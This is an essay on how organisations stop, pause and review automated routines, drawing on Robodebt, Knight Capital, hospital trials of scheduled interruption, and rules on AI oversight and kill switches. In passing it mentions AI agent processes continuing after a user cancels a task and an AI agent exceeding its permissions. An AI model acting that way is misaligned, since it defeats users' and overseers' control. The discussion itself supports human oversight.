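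The switch should act where the routine affects the outside world. At Knight, blocking orders on their way to the market would have worked whichever code was running, while removing code from servers worked only if the staff had diagnosed the fault correctly. Some regulators now require trading firms to have a kill function that cancels all their orders at once. Staff should rehearse using the switch to learn how long a stop takes and whether the people on duty have permission to order one.

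The organisation also needs a list of everything that depends on the routine. Debts raised under Robodebt led to deductions from people's current benefits, letters from private debt collectors and seized tax refunds, and by 2018 the government was also planning to stop some debtors from leaving the country. Ending the calculation does not end any of these. In November 2019 the government stopped basing new debts on averages alone, but it announced refunds only after the Solicitor-General advised in May 2020 that the government was bound to lose a claim for the money already collected. With AI agents, some processes may keep running after a user cancels the main task.

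A fallback has to be able to handle the workload. If the Department of Human Services had returned to checking about 20,000 files a year by hand, its officers could have reviewed only about 2 per cent of the cases Robodebt was sending out. This would not necessarily have cost much money, because the Royal Commission thought the old reviews had probably already found most of the overpayments by value. Doing far fewer reviews was therefore the better fallback. The department instead kept the volume high, and when the online system proved too hard for people to use, it had to bring in many temporary staff.

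Someone should write down why the routine stopped and what must be true before it restarts. Robodebt stopped for a while, though accounts of the pause differ. The National Anti-Corruption Commission describes a pause that began in January 2017 and ended after the Ombudsman's report. The Attorney-General's Department describes a partial suspension of averaging from February to August, for people who had received a first letter but had not finished their review. The department running the scheme used the time to improve the process, then went back to averaging, which it still used for between 52 and 66 per cent of debts in later years. A written condition such as "restart only when independent lawyers have confirmed that averaging is lawful" would have made resuming it much harder to justify.

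For the imaginary hospital's sepsis alert, a plan for stopping might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who may stop it | The physician who leads the sepsis team or, at night, the senior doctor on duty |
| Grounds | Reasonable concern for patients' safety, even if nobody knows the cause |
| Switch | A setting that hides alerts from staff but keeps calculating scores, which the IT team tests every three months |
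| What else uses the scores | The pharmacy's list of urgent antibiotic orders, and the weekly infection report |
| Fallback | Nurses screen patients by hand, and a notice on every ward tells them that the alert is off |
| Restart | The owner signs a note of why the alert stopped, what has changed, and which patients missed a screening in the meantime |

### Stopping by degrees

If nobody is sure that a routine is useless, the organisation can stop it gradually and watch what happens. One method is to keep the routine running but send its results to a file that only reviewers read. The hospital could run its sepsis scores this way for a month and count the patients whom the hidden alerts would have identified before the nurses did.

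Silent running works best when someone can establish the right answer separately. The 2014 comparison of averaged debts with debts calculated by hand was similar to a silent run, and gave a clear result before the scheme began. But silent running needs an end date, after which someone removes the code. Power Peg had no effect for nine years, but its code was still in place when an order with the wrong flag reached it.

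An agency can also reduce a routine's volume gradually. If it doubts whether its staff can take over from a program, it might give them 5 per cent of cases in the first week and 10 per cent in the second, and increase their share further only if they are keeping up. A gradual approach is also useful when starting a routine. The last part of Robodebt's limited release covered only about 1,000 people, but the department then went straight to 20,000 notices a week without properly evaluating the earlier trials.

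Making a change in stages reveals a fault only if each stage handles the kind of work that triggers it. Knight installed its new code over several days, but the trading programme it was written for did not begin until 1 August, so the missed server apparently received no orders it could mishandle before then. Limiting the number of servers would not have limited the damage, since one was enough to start the flood of orders. A cap on output would have been more effective. The SEC pointed out that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it.

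A third method is for the owner to turn the routine off for a few days, tell people whom to contact, and wait to see whether anyone needs it. This suits a report people are supposed to read every morning, because a reader who needs it will probably complain within a week. It is a poor test of anything people need only occasionally.

If a routine is needed λ times a month on average, at random, the chance that nobody needs it during a trial of *t* months is:

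P(no need) = e^(−λt)

Suppose an alarm prevents a serious mistake once a month on average. If the hospital switches it off for a one-day trial, there is a 97 per cent chance that nothing will happen, even though the alarm is valuable. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such mistake, the trial would have to last three times the average interval between them, which here is three months. The hospital should expect about three preventable mistakes in that time. For an alarm that prevents one serious mistake a year, the trial would take three years. Silent running is much better for such routines, as long as somebody acts on any serious danger that the hidden results reveal.

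### When stopping at once is more dangerous

An abrupt stop can do more harm than letting a routine carry on briefly, as when Ariane 5's inertial units shut down in flight. A payroll program that stops halfway may have paid half the staff, and restarting it from the beginning may pay those people twice. It is usually safer to let such a program finish its current payment, start no new ones, and record where it stopped.

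The choice depends on how much harm the routine does while people prepare an orderly stop. Let *h* be the harm per hour, *D* the number of hours an orderly stop takes, *G* the harm that the orderly stop itself does, and *A* the harm of stopping at once. An immediate stop is better when:

h × D + G > A

At Knight, *h* was enormous. At the average rate of loss, ten more minutes of preparation would have cost about $100 million, so cutting SMARS off immediately would have been right unless that did more damage. Knight would still have had to sell or buy back the shares from its earlier trades, but there would have been fewer of them.

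Suppose a program that calculates welfare payments pays 100,000 families and, because a rule has changed, gives 1,000 of them $50 too much each fortnight. Running it for another fortnight costs the government $50,000. If the agency turned it off immediately with nothing to replace it, 100,000 families might be unable to pay their rent, so the agency should keep paying while it corrects the calculation.

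The same agency should be much quicker to suspend a program that demands money. If it stops collecting debts for two weeks, it can still collect the genuine ones later, but a family that pays a false debt may have to go without something it needs. Staff should compare these harms in advance for each part of a routine, since they will have little time to do so in an emergency.

Some parts of a routine should not stop automatically. The Department of Human Services flagged the files of people who might need extra help, and under Robodebt it sometimes offered help from staff only to those whose flag was still current. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that these flags no longer expire automatically, and that staff remove one only after speaking to the person and getting confirmation that the person was no longer vulnerable.

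## Hospital trials of scheduled interruption

The histories of Robodebt and Knight Capital cannot show how much a better checkpoint would have helped, because neither can be compared with an otherwise identical case that had one. Hospital researchers can test the effect of an interruption more directly by interrupting a routine for some randomly chosen patients and continuing it for others. The trials described here concern ordinary care routines, some run by pumps, and none involves AI.

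Much of the best evidence comes from intensive care. A ventilator pushes air into a patient's lungs through a tube in the windpipe, which is uncomfortable, so a pump often delivers sedatives and painkillers continuously under a doctor's standing order. The justifying condition is that the patient still needs that dose. This often stops being true as the patient recovers, but a heavily sedated patient can't tell anyone, and the drugs make it hard for doctors to examine the brain. A daily pause lets staff see how the patient does without the drugs and makes them decide again whether to give more. Intensive care also suits trials because many patients have the same routine, staff watch them closely, and most results arrive within weeks.

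### Pausing sedation every day

Kress, Pohlman and colleagues (2000), in *Daily Interruption of Sedative Infusions in Critically Ill Patients Undergoing Mechanical Ventilation*, studied 128 adults at the University of Chicago. For 68 patients, starting 48 hours after enrolment, an investigator stopped the sedative and the morphine together each day. A research nurse watched until the patient became uncomfortable or could do at least three of four things on request, such as squeezing a hand. A study doctor then decided whether to resume the drugs. If agitation had ended the pause, staff restarted the drugs at half the previous rate. For the other 60 patients, doctors and nurses paused the drugs only when they chose to.

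The median time on a ventilator was 4.9 days with daily pauses in sedation and 7.3 days without. Patients with daily pauses were awake at some point on 85.5 per cent of the days they received sedatives, compared with 9 per cent for the others. Doctors also ordered fewer brain scans and other tests for unexplained changes in mental state in this group (6 against 16), presumably because they could examine a patient who was awake. *Daily interruption of sedative infusions and complications of critical illness*, a later review of 126 of the patients' charts, reported 13 complications with daily pauses and 26 without.

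A pause might help by letting the drug clear from the body or by making staff reconsider the dose, and the trial cannot separate the two. Among patients given the sedative midazolam, those who had daily pauses received a little over half as much as those who did not. Doses of propofol, which clears quickly, hardly differed between the two groups, yet Kress and colleagues found no sign that the benefit depended on the drug. This suggests that lower doses were not the whole explanation, but the evidence is weak because each drug subgroup had only about 30 patients.

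Girard, Kress and colleagues (2008), in *Efficacy and safety of a paired sedation and ventilator weaning protocol*, combined the daily pause in sedation with a second check, a breathing trial in which the patient breathes with little or no help for up to two hours while staff watch for signs of distress. All 336 patients, at four American hospitals, were due a breathing trial each day if they passed a safety screen. Half also had a daily pause in sedation beforehand. Staff first checked that the pause was safe and skipped it if, for example, the patient had active seizures. If a patient could not tolerate the pause, staff restarted the drugs at half the dose.

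Patients with pauses spent an average of 14.7 of the next 28 days alive and breathing without assistance, compared with 11.6 days for the others. The two groups took almost the same time to pass a first breathing trial, a median of 3.8 and 3.9 days. But the patients with pauses were more alert when they passed, and 54 per cent of them came off the ventilator the same day, compared with 40 per cent of the others. The pauses apparently made it easier for doctors to act once patients' lungs had recovered, but did not speed up the recovery itself.

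Within a year, 44 per cent of the patients with pauses had died, compared with 58 per cent of the others. Girard and colleagues calculate that the combined method saved one life for every seven patients, with a plausible range from one in about 4 to one in about 35, but they had no data to explain the effect. But sixteen patients with pauses pulled out their own breathing tubes, compared with six of the others. Only five of the sixteen and three of the six needed the tube back within two days, which suggests that many were ready to breathe alone before staff realised it.

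### When nurses already adjust the dose

Both trials compared daily pauses with usual care, which could involve heavy sedation. Girard and colleagues cite observational studies in which nearly half of intensive care patients were deeply sedated and could not be roused. The SLEAP trial tested whether pauses still help when staff are already trying to avoid deep sedation.

Mehta, Burry and colleagues (2012), in *Daily Sedation Interruption in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Patients*, analysed 423 patients at 16 centres in Canada and the United States. For every patient, nurses assessed sedation each hour and adjusted the drugs under a written protocol, aiming to keep the patient comfortable but easy to rouse. About half the patients also had a daily pause. It made no detectable difference to the time they spent on a ventilator:

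| | Kress and colleagues | Girard and colleagues | Mehta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care without required pauses | Usual sedation | Usual sedation, with daily breathing trials | Hourly adjustment under a protocol |
| Median days on a ventilator, with and without pauses | 4.9 and 7.3 | Not the main measure | 7 and 7 |
| Median days in intensive care, with and without pauses | 6.4 and 9.9 | 9.1 and 12.9 | 10 and 10 |
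| Breathing tubes removed by patients or by accident, with and without pauses | 2 and 4 | 16 and 6 | 10 and 12 |

In SLEAP, patients who had the pauses even received more sedative, averaging 102 mg of midazolam or its equivalent a day against 82 mg for the others. They also received about two-thirds more opioid painkiller. Nurses rated their workload slightly higher with the pauses, at 4.2 on a ten-point scale compared with 3.8. Mehta and colleagues suggest that staff's worries about discomfort and safety may partly explain the extra drugs.

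Staff carried out the pause on only 72 per cent of eligible days for the average patient. That probably does not explain the result, because patients who had more than three-quarters of their pauses did no better. A small benefit could still have gone undetected, since the researchers designed the trial to detect a reduction of two days. Staffing also differed. Research staff helped run or monitor the pauses in the two earlier trials, while in SLEAP the ordinary nurses did this alongside their usual work. An organisation that copies a successful checkpoint without the extra staff may not get the same result.

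Pauses did help one subgroup, the 66 surgical and trauma patients, whose median time to coming off the ventilator was 6 days with pauses and 13 without. Mehta and colleagues had predicted that medical patients would gain more, so this may be a chance finding in a small group. Even so, pauses may help some patients who are already treated under a good protocol.

Trials in children have had similar results to those in adults. *Sedation in Critically Ill Children with Respiratory Failure* describes one in India, where children with daily pauses spent less time on a ventilator than children sedated continuously, and one in Europe, where adding pauses to a sedation protocol brought no further benefit. But the two trials also differed in their patients and in how the units worked, so the protocol may not explain the different results.

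### What reviews and guidelines conclude

*Sedation protocols versus daily sedation interruption* (Nassar Junior and Park, 2016) pooled seven trials with 892 patients and found no significant difference between the two methods in deaths or time on a ventilator. The results were too uncertain to rule out a moderate difference in deaths.

In October 2026, Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, published a much larger review. *Does daily stopping of sedation reduce the time people spend on ventilators* covers 23 trials with nearly 6,000 adults and children. It concludes that daily pauses in sedation may shorten time on a ventilator by about 14 per cent, or one day for adults, and probably reduce deaths by around 3.5 per cent. Cochrane has low confidence in the first finding and moderate confidence in the second. The previous version, with nine trials and 1,282 patients,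 estimated a 13 per cent reduction in ventilator time but could not rule out a slight increase.

The new review makes SLEAP's null result look less decisive, but it combines trials that compared pauses with sedation protocols, with usual care, and with treating pain first and sedating only if necessary. An average across these trials cannot show whether pauses help patients whose nurses already adjust the dose every hour, because the benefit might come mainly from the trials against usual care.

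Guidelines do not clearly recommend one method over the other. The 2018 *Guidelines for the Prevention and Management of Pain, Agitation/Sedation, Delirium, Immobility* from the US-based Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM), as reproduced on the website Guideline Central, suggest light sedation over deep sedation and add that both daily pauses and nurse-run protocols can achieve it. The society updated the guidelines in 2025, before Cochrane's new review. According to UMEM Educational Pearls, a University of Maryland teaching site, the new advice on sedation concerns which drug to use.

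Researchers have also asked whether sedation is needed at all. NEJM Journal Watch describes a Scandinavian trial in which 700 adults on ventilators received either no sedation or light sedation with daily waking. Deaths within 90 days did not differ significantly, so omitting sedation had no clear survival advantage over keeping it light and interrupting it daily.

### Stop orders for urinary catheters

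A urinary catheter is a tube that drains the bladder. It stays in place until someone decides to remove it, so staff may leave it in after the patient stops needing it. Each extra day adds to the risk that bacteria will reach the bladder.

In *Stop Orders to Reduce Inappropriate Urinary Catheterization in Hospitalized Patients* (2008), Loeb and colleagues randomly assigned 692 patients at three hospitals in Ontario to a stop order or usual care. Under the stop order, which was written in advance, nurses were to remove the catheter unless the patient met a listed criterion for keeping it. The stop order reduced catheter use without an accepted reason by an average of 1.69 days per patient, and total use by 1.34 days. The reduction therefore came from days when the patient did not need the catheter, which are the days a checkpoint should eliminate.

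Urinary tract infections occurred in 19.0 per cent of patients with stop orders and 20.2 per cent of the others, but the trial was too small to rule out a reduction, or an increase, of about a third. Nurses had to reinsert the catheter in 8.6 per cent of patients with stop orders and 7.0 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Reviews report a much larger effect on infections. Meddings and colleagues (2010) combined 14 studies of reminders and stop orders and found that patients had catheters for 37 per cent less time, and that infections per 1,000 catheter-days fell by 52 per cent. In their 2014 review, infections fell by 53 per cent. Most of the studies compared a hospital before and after a change, so other improvements made at the same time may have contributed. A hospital may also act just after an unusually bad period, when infections would have fallen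 anyway.

Removing catheters sooner can prevent infections without lowering the rate per 1,000 catheter-days. Suppose a hospital has 20 infections in 4,000 catheter-days, or 5 per 1,000. If removing catheters sooner cuts both by a quarter, it has 15 infections in 3,000 catheter-days, which is still 5 per 1,000. So if every day with a catheter carries the same risk, shorter use cannot explain why the rate halved. The hospitals in the reviews probably also changed how they inserted or cared for catheters, or had fewer infections by chance. There is good evidence that stop orders reduce unnecessary catheter-days, but it is much less certain how many infections they prevent.

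### Antibiotic time-outs

Doctors often start a broad-spectrum antibiotic, which kills many kinds of bacteria, before they know what is wrong. Two or three days later, test results may show that the patient needs a narrower drug or none. An *antibiotic time-out* is a planned review at about that point.

The best controlled evidence comes from Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of an Opt-Out Protocol for Antibiotic De-Escalation in Patients With Suspected Sepsis*. They studied 767 patients at ten American hospitals. The patients were outside intensive care and still on broad-spectrum antibiotics, although their blood tests had found no bacteria. A 23-item safety check had excluded patients for whom stopping looked risky. For half the patients, a member of the study team contacted the clinician and presented stopping as the normal course. Clinicians who wanted to continue discussed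 their reasons and their plans for narrowing the treatment.

Even so, 79 per cent of these patients stayed on antibiotics, compared with 84 per cent under usual care, so the time-out changed the decision for about one patient in 20. That may justify a phone call, but it is a small effect for patients selected because stopping seemed safe. Among those who continued, the amount of treatment was about the same in both groups, and harmful events over the next 30 days were also similar. Clinicians' most common reason for continuing was a localised infection, which may often have been a good reason.

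Time-outs that doctors run by themselves seem to be less effective. Thom and colleagues (2019) studied one in which prescribers reviewed their own patients' antibiotics without help from specialists. Treatment became more appropriate, but total antibiotic use did not fall. Weiss and colleagues (2011) gave two teams in one intensive care unit the same daily checklist, but had a doctor prompt only one team about overlooked items. The prompted team's patients spent less time on antibiotics started without a confirmed infection, and fewer of them died. Neither study was randomised, but both fit the view that a checklist works better when someone else asks about it.

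### Reminders, renewals and automatic stops

These trials use several kinds of checkpoint, which differ mainly in what happens if nobody responds:

| Checkpoint | If nobody responds | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Treatment continues | Busy staff ignore it |
| Required renewal | Someone chases the prescriber for a decision | Staff renew without thinking |
| Automatic stop | Treatment ends | A patient loses treatment they still need |

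The catheter order in the trial by Loeb and colleagues was a safer version of an automatic stop, because a nurse checked the patient against the criteria before removing the catheter. A sedation pause also stops the treatment, but someone watches the patient during it. The opt-out calls were closer to a required renewal, although antibiotics continued if the clinician did nothing.

None of the trials compared all three methods directly. In their 2010 review, Meddings and colleagues found a statistically significant reduction in the length of catheter use for stop orders but not for reminders. The average reduction was larger in the reminder studies, but their results varied so much that it could have been due to chance, so the review does not show that stop orders work better.

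Automatic stops are easiest to defend when the need ends at a predictable time. Doctors know beforehand, for example, how long a patient will need antibiotics to prevent infection during an operation. But a patient with an infected heart valve may need weeks of treatment, and an order that expires over a weekend could interrupt it by accident. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American charity that studies medication errors, has long warned about such lapses. There seem to be no good figures on how often they happen, partly because a missing dose may look like a decision to stop.

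In a related trial, Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a computer block on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that makes it more dangerous. Clinicians gave up the order after 57 per cent of blocks, against about 14 per cent under the usual arrangements. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. The block prevented new treatment, whereas an automatic stop ends existing treatment, but both are effective because they are hard to override, even when the clinician is right.

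Required renewal looks like the best choice for treatments that some patients need longer than others, as long as someone follows up on unanswered renewal requests. This judgement is based on the mechanisms and harms involved, since no trial has established it.

### How far the lesson carries

The sedation trials suggest that scheduled interruption helps most where nothing else adjusts the routine. The evidence for this is limited because it comes from comparing separate trials. Each trial randomly assigned patients to have pauses or not, but whether a trial used a protocol was not random. SLEAP took place years after the Chicago trial, in different hospitals and with different rules about drugs, and any of these differences could have contributed to its result.

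Adjustments also have to respond to changes in the condition that justifies the routine. Nurses in SLEAP reassessed every hour how much sedation each patient needed. Moody's analysts constantly adjusted their models but seldom asked whether the models' premises still held. A daily pause might have added little for the nurses, but a similar one could have been valuable at Moody's if it had made people examine those premises.

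Much of the benefit in hospitals may come from how the body handles sedatives. Some build up during a continuous infusion, so a pause helps the patient even if nobody learns anything from it. A program that calculates benefit payments has no such buildup, so switching it off for an hour each day would achieve nothing unless someone used the hour to check it.

Intensive care patients are also expected to need less sedation as they recover, so a daily check has a good chance of finding that the need has fallen. Most software routines remain justified for months or years, so a daily interruption would nearly always show that the routine was still justified. The square-root rule would give these routines a much longer interval.

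Nurses can see within minutes that a pause was a mistake and can restart the drug at half the dose. Public agencies rarely have either advantage. If an agency suspends a family's benefit to see whether it is still needed, no one is there to notice the harm. Restarting at half the rate would not help either, because a family that still qualifies is entitled to the full amount.

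## What laws and regulators require

The hospitals in these trials could design their own checkpoints, but legislatures or regulators often set them for banks, trading firms, public agencies and employers. The rules differ in what starts a review, who carries it out, what has to stop, and what happens if nobody acts. The last difference is especially important for routines that are no longer justified, since they often continue through neglect.

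### Models in American banks

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervise American banks, issued joint guidance on the models that banks use for tasks such as estimating losses on loans. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7. The agencies asked each bank to keep an inventory of its models, and suggested including each model's purpose, the people responsible for it, and how long the bank expected it to remain valid. This last entry resembles an expiry date, but the model did not stop when the period ended.

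OCC (2011) told banks to review every model at least once a year to check whether it was "working as intended" and whether the bank was testing it enough. The review could simply confirm earlier work, so a reviewer could approve a model every year without asking whether the bank still needed it.

To prevent rubber-stamping, the guidance relied on *effective challenge*, which the Federal Reserve defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. Effective challenge depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. The lawyers who questioned Robodebt, for example, were competent but had too little influence, and a department head with enough influence might have no incentive to find a fault.

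The OCC warned that a model's users are a poor substitute for independent reviewers. Users are less likely to question a result that benefits them, and may think a model is safe because its results look favourable. The OCC also wanted banks to check whether changes in products, clients or markets meant a model needed replacing. Its example was a credit model that ignores changes in lending standards, so the bank makes costly mistakes before the model's performance visibly worsens. Moody's models had much the same problem before 2008.

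On 17 April 2026 the two supervisors, together with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge but is looser in other respects:

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How often to review | Every model at least once a year | Depends on the model's purpose, method, changes and data |
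| Inventory | Banks should keep one | Described as common industry practice |
| Banks covered | Any bank, with simpler methods where models matter less | Mainly those with assets above $30 billion |

The new guidance has no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of models breaks a law or makes the bank unsafe. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the agency had already told small community banks that they did not have to validate their models every year.

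The new guidance drops the yearly minimum for reviews. There is a good argument for this, since reviewing every model at the same interval wastes effort on harmless ones. But a bank that wants fewer reviews can now argue that a model is low-risk, and an examiner who disagrees has no fixed deadline to cite, while the model keeps running unless someone acts.

Under the 2026 guidance, a bank may decide that a model is too unimportant for close review, but it should watch for conditions that would make the model important. Suppose a bank approves a model for a $5 million loan portfolio and later uses it for $5 billion of loans. The code may be the same, but the original reason for light review no longer applies. The Federal Reserve also warns that a sound, accurate model can be risky if a bank misuses it, and advises banks to check that models bought from outside vendors "remain fit for purpose".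 When a model no longer performs as expected, the guidance suggests adjusting it, adding a correction or redeveloping it, but does not list retirement as an option.

The guidance's definition of a model leaves a larger gap, because it excludes simple arithmetic and most software that follows fixed rules. A bank program that kept charging a fee under a repealed rule would be a clear example of a routine whose justification has lapsed, but the guidance probably wouldn't cover it, so the bank would have to rely on its other controls.

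The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions. On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a separate framework for examiners, announced in the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). The name comes from a presidential order of 29 September that told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*

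OCC (2026) makes purpose the first of the framework's six pillars, using the word to mean the actions a system is allowed to take. This could help an examiner find an AI agent that has exceeded its permissions, but it would help less with one that stays within them while doing work the bank no longer needs. Under the framework, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

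Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that before first using a system, and again after a material change, a bank may record what could require a human to review or suspend it. This is optional, because the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

### Algorithmic trading in Europe

Since January 2018, a European Union regulation known as RTS 6 has required firms that trade by algorithm to assess their algorithms, controls and emergency plans every year. A firm's risk managers write a validation report, its internal auditors, if it has any, check the report, and its senior managers approve it. The firm must then correct any deficiencies. It must also test whether its systems could handle twice the heaviest message traffic of the previous six months.

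Markets can change in seconds, so RTS 6 requires immediate controls in addition to the yearly assessment. Staff must monitor trading as it happens, and automatic alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that causes them. Each firm must also have a *kill function* that lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every market it uses.

These requirements address much of what went wrong at Knight Capital. But a kill function cannot reverse completed trades. Cancelling orders also achieves little if the algorithm keeps sending new ones, so the firm must be able to disconnect it as well.

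The yearly assessment mainly tests whether algorithms and controls work properly, and firms do not have to show that they still need each strategy. This omission is less serious in trading than elsewhere, because a firm that keeps running an unprofitable strategy loses its own money and will probably notice. However, a firm cannot use profits to judge dormant code, since Power Peg caused no losses for nine years before it contributed to enormous losses.

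If a firm skips its assessment, it breaks the law, but its algorithms keep running. Regulators therefore have to check whether firms have done the work properly. Britain kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU, and in August 2025 its Financial Conduct Authority published a review of ten firms, which found good practice but also weaknesses in some firms' compulsory yearly self-assessments. Ten firms are too few to estimate how common such weaknesses are.

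### High-impact AI in the US government

American federal agencies must "safely discontinue" any use of "high-impact" AI that does not comply with a set of minimum practices, including testing, monitoring, staff training, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set this requirement in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety.

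The memorandum also requires an impact assessment before the agency starts using the AI. The assessment must include the AI's purpose, its expected benefit compared with the agency's existing process, the effects of not using AI, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. Agencies must update the assessment periodically and monitor for changes in both the system and the setting where they use it.

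These requirements come close to making the agency decide whether it would start the routine today. But the duty to stop depends on whether the agency has followed the minimum practices. Suppose an agency introduces AI to sort applications during a backlog, and the backlog later clears. If the agency tests the system, trains its staff, and records in an updated assessment that the benefit has almost disappeared, it has followed the minimum practices, and the memorandum does not force it to stop.

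An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if following it would increase risks overall or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must personally confirm each year that the waiver is still valid, and a significant change in conditions also calls for a reassessment. Combining a yearly check with reassessment after a change is sensible, but the memorandum does not say that a waiver ends automatically if the officer does not confirm it. Under the same memorandum, the council of chief AI officers ends after five years unless OMB authorises it to continue.

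Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the practices. FedScoop, a government technology news site, asked 28 agencies what they had done and reported that some had met the requirements, including the Labor Department, NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency. Others had reclassified AI uses or still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline.

Reclassifying a use of AI as not high-impact can be legitimate, since the AI's output may not be the principal basis for a decision that an official makes mainly on other evidence. But an agency can also reclassify a use to avoid the required practices and the duty to stop. As a partial safeguard, the memorandum requires an official to explain in writing why a use is not high-impact if it is of a kind presumed to be, and requires the agency to publish a summary. The chief AI officer can revisit the decision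 at any time. These checks may vary in quality, since FedScoop earlier found that agencies differed in how carefully they determined whether a use was high-impact.

### Canada's directive and its own review date

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019, applies to systems that help make administrative decisions, including systems that only follow fixed rules. A program that calculates benefits can therefore fall within it even if nobody would call the program AI.

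A department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system in one of four impact levels. The requirements increase with the level, as Bitar, Hall and Deshaies describe in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*. Outside experts must review systems at the upper three levels. At the top two, a human must make the final decision, and the department needs a contingency plan in case the system becomes unavailable. The plan should work equally well as a fallback when the department suspends the system on purpose or a routine lapses.

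The Directive originally required the Treasury Board Secretariat, the central office that oversees it, to review the Directive itself every six months to keep the rules up to date as technology changed. Bitar and colleagues, who worked at the Secretariat, found that six months was too short. The amendments from the first review took more than 18 months to finish, so three more reviews could fall due before the government had acted on the first. By the time the new text appeared, the government's use of AI had changed significantly.

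Frequent reviews also took staff away from helping departments follow the rules. The team was likely to be working on a review at any given time, and sometimes on two. It had little new evidence to examine, because departments had published only five impact assessments since the Directive took effect. Frequent rule changes would also have made it harder for departments to plan.

Bitar and colleagues proposed a review at least every two years, with extra reviews when the government's chief information officer requested them. This design is better because the extra reviews can deal with urgent problems, while the longer interval leaves time to make changes. The square-root rule doesn't account for that time, since it assumes that staff can fix a problem as soon as a review finds it. If a repair takes 18 months, reviewing more often may only lengthen the list of repairs.

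Staff on the third review also found that departments did not have to tell the public why they were automating a decision, and recommended adding questions about this to the impact assessment. In 2023 the government adopted both the two-year interval and the new questions. Departments now have to explain which needs the system will meet, whether they considered non-automated alternatives, and what would happen without the system.

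Departments should consider these questions about purpose again when they update the assessment, which they must do on a schedule they choose and when the system's functions or scope change. But the reason for using a system can disappear while its functions and scope stay the same, and the system continues if the department does nothing. The government can impose penalties for breaking the Directive, but the Secretariat had not disciplined anyone when Bitar and colleagues wrote.

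### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a duty to suspend that depends on risk, so an organisation may have to stop using a system even if all its paperwork is in order. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and public benefits. Three of its articles work together:

- **Article 14** requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it.
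- **Article 26** requires the organisation using the system, called the *deployer*, to give that oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and promptly inform the supplier and the authorities.
- **Article 72** requires the supplier to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life and to check that it still complies with the Act.

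Article 14, which Langer and colleagues reprint in full, requires that overseers be able to interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse a particular output, and should be aware of automation bias.

The Act does not make clear how often a deployer should re-examine its oversight. Langer and colleagues point out that it is also unclear whether evidence of a failure should prompt a new check. They expect technical standards to help, but warn that without clear standards an organisation could defend almost any arrangement after the fact.

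The duty to suspend could apply to some lapsed routines. If a high-risk AI system kept denying a benefit under criteria that a court had struck down, the agency would have good reason to think the system endangered people's rights. A system that had merely become useless would not trigger the duty. Most simple programs would not trigger it either, because the Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. The Act probably would not have covered Robodebt's averaging formula.

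The Act's high-risk rules also generally exempt systems that were on the market before the rules began to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities must bring their older systems into line by August 2030 regardless, but private firms have no such deadline. This exemption is awkward for lapsed routines, because a firm's old hiring system might avoid the rules for as long as the firm leaves it unchanged.

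Under the timetable that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026, the high-risk duties do not yet apply in December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The agreed dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, other laws, such as those on data protection or discrimination, may require a deployer to suspend a harmful system, but Article 26 does not.

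### New York City's yearly bias audit

New York City has the strictest default of these rules, because an employer loses the right to use a tool if nobody renews its audit. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city.

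The auditor calculates a *selection rate* for each sex and for each racial or ethnic group, which is the share of candidates the tool selects. Dividing a group's rate by the highest rate gives its *impact ratio*. Suppose a tool selects 80 of 200 men and 45 of 150 women:

Impact ratio for women = (45/150) / (80/200) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

A common American rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although it might face a discrimination claim.

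The audit also provides little evidence of whether the tool is still useful. Suppose an employer hires telephone sales staff using a tool that scores candidates' voices, and the job later moves to written chat. The tool might select men and women at the same rate and pass every audit while measuring a skill the job no longer requires.

Compliance appears low but is hard to measure. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5 per cent, and notices to candidates from 13.

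The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. The city interprets this narrowly. A tool counts if, for example, its score outweighs every other factor in the decision. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools qualify, so a missing report may mean that an employer has no such tool, believes its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law. An outsider cannot tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

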